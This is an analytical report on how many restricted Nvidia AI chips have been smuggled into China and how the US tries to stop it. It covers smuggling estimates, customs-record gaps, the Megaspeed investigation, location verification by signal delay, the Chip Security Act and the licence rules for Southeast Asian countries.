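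The resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averages simulated results from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because it has more cases with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the resale figure than one might expect from the weighting, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging them pulls the median up.

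Averaging also narrows the range, so the combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either estimate. But the two estimates rely on overlapping evidence, so their errors are less likely to cancel out than those of independent measurements. Several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, even though its model gives about a one-in-twenty chance that it is below 290,000.

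### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two earlier estimates are similar. In the first, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and forward some of the chips.

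CNAS also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that gave quantities, those for whole servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for separate cards about 400. These figures implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the count to the end of 2025. Its estimate was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

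| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | about 140,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 |

Epoch's estimate of the number of chips is about 25% higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined, but its estimate of total computing power is nearly 50% higher because it assumes a newer mix of chips. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or similar models, which the Financial Times had described as both the most wanted and the most widely available. This is also why Epoch's estimate of smuggled computing power triples between 2024 and 2025, while its estimate of the number of chips rises by only two-thirds.

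The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and uses a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch also takes its vendor numbers and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, and it thanks the analysts behind both earlier estimates for their comments. All three rely on largely the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters met unusually large sellers, all three estimates would be too high.

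These estimates depend heavily on a few reports. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when it added the Super Micro case, after the charges became public. Epoch AI has since included its smuggling estimate in its data on who owns the world's AI chips, so its figures for China have the same uncertainty.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Economists look for evasion by comparing two countries' customs records, a check that does not depend on brokers or indictments. For every legal shipment, one government records an export and the other records an import. In September 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch compared the records of Malaysia and China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

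Smuggling would produce a gap like this. The trade is legal in China, so the buyer there can declare the servers honestly, but the sender in Malaysia has good reason to call them something else. Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026 with papers describing them as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. There was also plenty of hardware to divert. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million in March 2023, Tom's Hardware reported, though many of those machines were presumably for Malaysia's new data centres.

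The gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures could also have innocent explanations. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but that adds only a few per cent, and the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January fall into different years, but this would mostly even out over two years. Classification could matter more, because the customs heading for computers covers laptops as well as AI servers, and officials in the two countries may put the same machine under different subheadings.

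The most serious alternative is indirect trade. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made, and exports by the last destination the exporter knew about. Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds an ordinary server, or one with H20s while those were legal, and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong who resells it to Shenzhen. Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong and China would record an import from Malaysia, even though nobody broke any rules. This convention can also hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia should count in China as Taiwanese, so it would add to the gap only if the importer named Malaysia as its origin.

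Prices and matching records could help settle this. If the missing servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, they are probably AI servers. Legal resale becomes more likely if Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore show a surplus that roughly matches the missing servers. Epoch describes the data as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, and that wording seems about right.

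Even if the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers, it would account for only part of Epoch's total. It would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power implied by the Super Micro case, or about 90,000 at the price Lui allegedly paid for H100 servers, assuming eight chips in each. Because Malaysia is only one route, the difference is consistent with Epoch's larger estimate, but it makes the very lowest estimates harder to believe.

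### Nvidia's denials

For a long time, Nvidia's public position was that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion (quoted in Tom's Hardware). Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that in October 2025, after the New York Times had raised questions about Megaspeed, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips that had been taken out of data centres abroad and reassembled in China. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" but investigated every credible tip, according to Wall Street Pit's *Nvidia Denies DeepSeek Is Using Its Banned Blackwell Chips*. The company also called the claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite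 US Export Controls*, which draws on the news agency AFP.

Later events have contradicted the general denial. Hsu's guilty plea in the Gatekeeper case became public in that same month, and Sun's followed in October 2026. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to L.A. Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a long supply chain and said the leak was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer". He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted anything.

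Huang also said he first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?* The company's public denials were therefore a poor guide to what he thought, perhaps even when it made them, though his suspicion does not prove that they were false.

Nvidia's narrower denials are harder to judge. Huang told the committee that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Nobody has publicly proved the DeepSeek story either, but deceiving inspectors with a staged data centre looks more plausible since prosecutors described the rows of dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Neither the denials nor the admission included a number, so they don't help much in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

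### New allegations and the missing estimate for 2026

The largest single allegation was published too late to be included in any of the estimates. In November 2026 The Information reported that a network including Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify the claim. If it were true and replaced Epoch's entry for Megaspeed, the tally of public allegations would rise from 282,000 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents before any adjustment for undetected cases.

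The figure of 240,000 may be closer to the number of chips the network handled than to the number it smuggled. In Mint's breakdown, $4.6 billion of the total went through Megaspeed, which is the value of everything the company is known to have imported, and Nvidia's staff had located a majority of those chips in data centres outside China. Outlook India also says the network supplied some Chinese customers with computing over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia, which requires no chip to enter China. The Information describes mostly H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch took the missing Megaspeed chips to be mostly of the newer generation. If both are right, replacing one figure with the other would leave some chips out.

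No public estimate yet covers 2026. Epoch thought in April that smuggling might decline, because investigators had disrupted several large operations and the US government had loosened its rules on some chips for China. But it was unsure how many chips would arrive legally under the looser rules, and any shortfall would leave demand for smuggled ones.

Attempts at diversion continued. Malaysian officers found 72 misdeclared servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, and they suspect the same group was behind the 30 found in October. They value the seizures linked to the group at just over $25 million and have not said where the servers were going. At Super Micro prices, the chips Epoch estimates were diverted in 2025 alone would be worth about $8.5 billion, roughly 340 times as much.

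## Checking buyers and locating chips after the sale

Customs seizures stop very little diversion, so the controls depend mostly on checking buyers and chips. Before a sale, the seller checks whether the buyer is what it claims to be. Afterwards, the seller or BIS checks whether the chips are where the buyer promised to put them.

### Questions before the sale

The basic check on a buyer is "know your customer", or KYC. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that exporters usually ask for a company's name, address, incorporation date, affiliations and financial statements. Some also look the company up in the local business register. Exporters can identify a made-up company this way, but a shell company exists on paper and can answer all of these questions.

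For riskier sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to ask who ultimately owns the buyer, who its directors are and where the chips will run. Exporters would then compare every name with the Entity List and other American blacklists. Software can do this quickly, but it finds only the ownership links in its database.

BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", signs that goods may not be going to the declared destination. Examples are an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business and a configuration that wouldn't work at the declared site. A seller who notices a red flag must inquire further, and may not tell sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the goods are for.

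A seller of AI servers can check for one red flag, an order too large for the buyer's data centre, by calculating the power and space the servers need. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 servers need about 10 megawatts, plus power for cooling. At four servers to a rack, they also need floor space for 250 racks. If the buyer's data centre has a 2-megawatt connection, it can run at most a fifth of the order. Power and floor space are harder to fake than a letter about the buyer's plans, because the electricity company and the landlord keep their own records.

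The comparison can still flag honest buyers and miss smugglers. An honest company may order chips a year before its power connection is ready, since both take a long time to arrive. A smuggler with a real data centre can order exactly as many chips as the building would hold and then send the servers elsewhere, which someone would have to inspect the building to discover.

### Inspections after the sale

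In BIS's own inspections, called end-use checks, an officer visits the declared address and compares the equipment with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the serial numbers of a random sample, looking for tampered labels, and testing whether the machines work. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case make that last step look essential. The strongest test is to turn a chip on and have it prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

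Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be in the building they are visiting. Export filings show only how many a company has received over time, and most buyers have no duty to keep an inventory of each site for BIS.

Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage, especially with real-time deepfakes. Another proposal is the random return request, in which BIS would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, which would check and return them. This would also work for chips still in their boxes. It should not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace about nine of every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip, which it doesn't have.

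### BIS's capacity

BIS made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, a proposal by a Democratic congresswoman from California (Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Those checks covered every kind of controlled item, not only chips. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, worth more than $500 billion. If each check had followed up a different application, BIS would have checked about 3% of them. Most of the chips that went to Malaysia in those years needed no licence, so they weren't included in that total.

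In 2025 BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad. In July 2026 the head of the agency, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and asked for 65. The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for the 2026 fiscal year, and he requested $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. He said it should be "orders of magnitude larger". The whole agency had a budget of $235 million and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, asked for $450 million.

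Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs in April 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*. That is almost 12 times BIS's entire budget for fiscal 2026.

It is less clear how much money BIS would need. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. CNAS argued in 2025 that more enforcement would probably pay for itself through fines. Kessler's figures give this some support, since penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the large settlements he described involved chip-making equipment, chip-design software, micro-electronics and automotive software, and a small reseller that smuggles GPUs may not have the money to pay a fine.

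CNAS also proposed paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty, as the American securities regulator does. This may be the cheapest way to improve detection, because a large smuggling scheme needs warehouse workers, freight agents and bookkeepers, any of whom could know more about it than an inspector would learn in a day.

### Megaspeed as a test of the checks

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, went through almost all of these checks. It started in 2023 and rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Thairath Online reports that its customers include Alibaba, which American rules allowed.

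Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including at least 136,000 GPUs, according to customs records that Bloomberg examined (described in Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allows for up to 50,000 missing chips, which leaves about 86,000 accounted for.

Comparing chip purchases with data centre power and space seems to have worked in Megaspeed's case. Its 136,000 GPUs would need about 170 megawatts before cooling at the rate for H100 servers, and more than half were newer Blackwell chips, which use more power each. American officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the data centres it had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

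The ownership checks were less conclusive. Nvidia said that Megaspeed operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS examined company records in September 2026 and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed also bought up to $2 billion of hardware from Aivres, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The United States had already sanctioned Inspur for supplying supercomputing hardware to the Chinese military, so a seller that knew this would have had good reason to ask more questions.

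Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. The inspections began late that year, when BIS visited a Malaysian site and became more concerned. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) describes what followed, based on a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The department has not announced charges against the company.

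Nvidia also sent staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. They reported no evidence of diversion, but some of the equipment was still in boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team look inside some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

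Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, while the Entity List also binds resellers. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Megaspeed had kept buying chips in the meantime and asked whether Nvidia's ban had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted for months to blacklist the company.

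Commerce has not explained the delay. Evidence was probably not the only reason for it, because Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, the administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. When Commerce listed Megaspeed, it also listed six companies linked to it in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

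Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it follows American export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. No public evidence shows that it sent chips to China. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan filings in which a Chinese company had offered a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips as collateral. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre with links to Huang, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent hardware there, according to Gill's *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'*. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters typed the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte would not name the first buyer.

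### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned and returned in November, conceded to senators that smuggling happens. He said he had known since 2024 about a government investigation into Megaspeed. He also said he learned of the no-sell decision some time after Teter made it, but he could not recall when. He did not know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about the decision.

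In November 2025, five months after that decision, Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. He later insisted under oath that his statements had been truthful, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. They may have been truthful in a narrow sense, since a customer's refusal to open its boxes doesn't prove that it smuggled chips. But he left out that the inspectors had not seen everything, which makes their failure to find diversion weaker evidence that none occurred.

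WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that senators were sceptical of Jensen Huang's denial that Nvidia had knowingly supplied smugglers, partly because he acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang. The relationship had begun in late 2024 and continued after he knew of the ban, and he had not told Nvidia's board about it. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling but did not regard the company as a target.

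It remains unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as in charge of it, but Teter told them he was not, according to The Korea Times. Huang said Nvidia had since created two senior compliance posts and a board committee on national security and export controls. He also argued that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

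### Nvidia's approved-customer list

Nvidia had already begun checking its Asian buyers more strictly earlier in 2026. The Vietnamese news site Soha, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company drew up a list of approved customers and left off more than half of its former buyers in Asia. Nvidia employees now visit data centres, verify contracts and interview the people who will use the chips. The Commerce Department takes part in the checks. A company that fails them can correct the problem and reapply. The Financial Times' sources linked the stricter checks to a chip shortage in China.

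The list suggests that Nvidia could have checked its buyers much more thoroughly earlier, when it was saying that it saw no evidence of diversion. It does not show that more than half of the old customers were smugglers, because some may have been small resellers that could not show who their own customers were, or firms with slow paperwork.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Inspections happen occasionally, and a smuggler can move chips between them. Location verification is a way to check much more often, without a visit. It depends on the secret key that each modern Nvidia data-centre chip contains. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

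greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. China's island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 kilometres away, and the Chinese mainland is slightly further.

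| Reply arrives within | Chip is at most this far away | Could it be on Hainan or the mainland? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | No |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | No |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes |

Real signals take longer because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables don't run in straight lines, and every router adds a little delay. A chip that hasn't been tampered with therefore always looks further away than it is. In Malaysia this hardly matters, because a chip has about 12 milliseconds to reply. In Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, even a one-millisecond reply would not be enough to show that the chip is outside China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the area by combining the delays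 from several landmarks, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

A smuggler can't pass the test by having an ordinary computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward the request to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, which takes at least 25 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre links could make a chip seem closer than it is, but this works only if the verifier converts time into distance at typical internet speeds. If the verifier uses the speed of light, as above, no cable can make the chip seem closer than it is. The more serious risks are that someone extracts the key from a chip or gains control of a landmark server and falsifies the times.

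A fast reply is good evidence of where a chip is at that moment, but a slow one proves very little because the network may be congested. No reply could mean that the chip is in China, or that it is broken, switched off or still in its box. Delay measurements would have cleared most of Megaspeed's installed chips without a visit, but they would not have located the chips still in boxes. A deadline for new chips to come online would help with this, as would random return requests. The method also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting computing time in Malaysia would pass the check.

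The equipment is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have already demonstrated a simple version on H100s. GPS would give a more precise position, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

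*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but that they have serious shortcomings their supporters have not discussed enough. It favours a central system based on these delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up the leads. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That seems sensible, since a chipmaker that found its chips in China would have to report a good customer, and perhaps its own failure to check.

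### Fleet Intelligence and hidden trackers

Nvidia has developed its own software, called Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. At first, customers could choose whether to use it. Shortly before the Senate hearing, the company announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States would have to use it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

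This requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed, but not someone who buys servers for a made-up American customer, as the Gatekeeper defendants allegedly did. Nvidia runs the system, so the system's value depends on what the company does when a chip stops responding.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had also secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to Boston Global Forum's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro. Unlike delay measurements, a tracker works while the chips are in a box, but smugglers who know about trackers can look for them. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, took the tracking as a sign that even Trump saw the failures of export controls. The tracking can be read at least as easily as ordinary police work, since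 investigators also put trackers in shipments of other contraband.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, to allow reliable checks on whether they had gone to a forbidden country. Companies would also have to report credible information about diversion.

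The bill would let Commerce choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of delay measurements, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that a company can prepare for regularly scheduled inspections. The Super Micro indictment suggests she is right. Commerce could fix this by making the visits random in its rules.

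The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott was the last person whose approval they needed, and he approved on the morning of Huang's hearing.

### Privacy, security and lost sales

One objection is privacy, since customers may not want a foreign government or their supplier to know where their machines are or what they are doing. Delay measurements reveal a maximum distance rather than an address, and don't require access to the data on the chip. But a central register of who owns each chip, and where it is, would contain sensitive information that attackers would want.

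Opponents also worry that tracking could weaken the chips' security. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that it would create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on American firms, and that better vetting of customers and resellers would be more effective. Nvidia has warned against "backdoors" and "kill switches". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip's functions. This answers the complaint about kill switches but doesn't fully answer the one about vulnerabilities, because any new software that accepts messages from a network can have bugs. How much risk this adds depends on how well the chipmakers write the software. Hoefer's alternative has problems too, as the vetting of Megaspeed showed.

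The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also doubted that tracking would work, writing in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

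The commercial objection is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report their location to Washington and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Transformer replies that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers would give up a lot by switching. That could change as Chinese chips improve. Nvidia's new requirement will be a useful test of the objection, because neoclouds that don't want tracking can buy other chips.

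## Which countries need a licence, and the case for and against adding more

BIS can't examine every buyer of AI chips, so it uses the buyer's country to decide which orders it reviews before they ship. The United States has sorted countries in three ways since January 2025. A Malaysian company that wanted 5,000 H100s would have needed a licence under the first scheme, could have bought them without one under the second, and needs one again under the third.

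### Worldwide tiers with caps

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without a cap for use in those countries. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

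Each middle country had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

Small orders did not count towards the national cap. A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A large company could also avoid the cap by becoming a "validated end user", which meant passing one security review instead of applying for a licence for each order. With this status, a company from a middle-tier country could install up to about 320,000 H100s in a single country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25% outside the top tier in total, and had to keep at least half in the United States.

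These caps were tight for the countries buying the most chips. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of GPUs in April 2025 alone, equivalent to about 78,000 H100s at the $35,000 each that Greg Lui allegedly paid. That is more than Malaysia's cap for three years, although some of those chips would have counted against the American cloud companies' allowances instead.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests at the time from industry and American partners and allies.

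### Licences for a short list

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explains that the older rules stayed in force. Exporters therefore went back to the October 2023 list, which covered China, other embargoed states, and countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam that BIS regarded as a security or diversion concern. Exports to most other countries needed no licence, so data centres in Singapore and Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips as freely as those in Germany.

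Chinese-owned companies in those places still needed a licence. BIS confirmed this in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, a year into the pause, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The requirement dated from November 2023, so the need for a reminder suggests that some sellers thought the pause covered more than it did.

### The five countries and the Emirates

The current scheme keeps the 2023 list and adds to it. Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

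BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries case by case. It considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of getting a licence by strengthening both. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a worse position in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

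Buyers with an American parent don't need a licence. Amazon can ship H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia if the exporter files a monthly report that names the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the model and number of chips.

The new rule is stricter than one might expect in two ways. It abolished the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, so a Malaysian university that wants a single server with eight H100s now generally needs a licence. It also gives Singapore case-by-case review, whereas BIS presumes approval for most countries that were already on the list and not under embargo, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out. On paper, Singaporean companies therefore now face a less favourable default than companies in countries that have worried BIS since 2023.

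The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group of favoured partners but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, except for a list of approved buyers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list includes Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It also includes the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42, but only for 270 days. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) notes that their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To stay on the list they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval.

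An Emirati shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, but intermediaries don't have to be. That seems a weak point, because intermediaries did much of the alleged diverting in the Super Micro case.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule, as written | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German company | No cap | No licence | No licence |
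| Malaysian company | Licence above about 1,700 H100s a year, within a national cap of about 50,000 | No licence | Licence, case by case |
| American cloud company's site in Malaysia | Licence, or validated status with a 7% limit | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Emirati company not on the approved list | Same as the Malaysian company | Licence | Licence, approval presumed |
| Chinese company outside China | Denial presumed | Denial presumed | Denial presumed |

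### The case for watching risky countries more closely

BIS issued the November rule, but says in its press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, of resisting tougher restrictions. President Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had wanted to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026).

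The argument for such a rule starts from the fact that AI chips are physical, scarce and made by few firms, so a government can hope to control where they go. This is mostly true, and the premium that Chinese buyers paid in 2025 shows how scarce the chips were in China. But few firms are involved only at the start of the supply chain, and by the time a server reaches Malaysia there may be hundreds of possible buyers. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to control chips somewhere, but it doesn't show that the buyer's country is the best place to do it. Nvidia's list of approved customers and the proposals for location checks also rely on the chips coming from few firms.

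Supporters also argue that requiring a licence gives BIS information before the chips leave. But applicants can lie, and Company-1 could have given BIS the same false records it allegedly gave Super Micro.

BIS is harder to fool than a seller, partly because it can consult the intelligence agencies and partly because it sees every seller's applications. Megaspeed bought hardware through more than one supplier, and each supplier would normally know only about its own sales. If those purchases had needed a licence, one office would have seen all $4.6 billion of them and could have compared the total with Megaspeed's data centres. BIS could also have acted sooner. It had concerns about Megaspeed about two years before it put the company on the Entity List, and a licence requirement would have let it hold up the next shipment without accusing anyone of anything. This seems to be the best argument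 for requiring a licence.

Strong evidence supports a further premise, that a diverted chip is hard to recover. American officials have no power to seize chips in China, so seizures like those in the Gatekeeper case and at Kuala Lumpur airport have to happen before the hardware gets there.

All this supports checking buyers in advance, but choosing which buyers to check by country makes sense only if the risk is concentrated in countries that BIS can identify. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says most reported cases of the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records also suggests that the risk is concentrated there. But reported cases are a biased sample, because investigators find more where they look harder.

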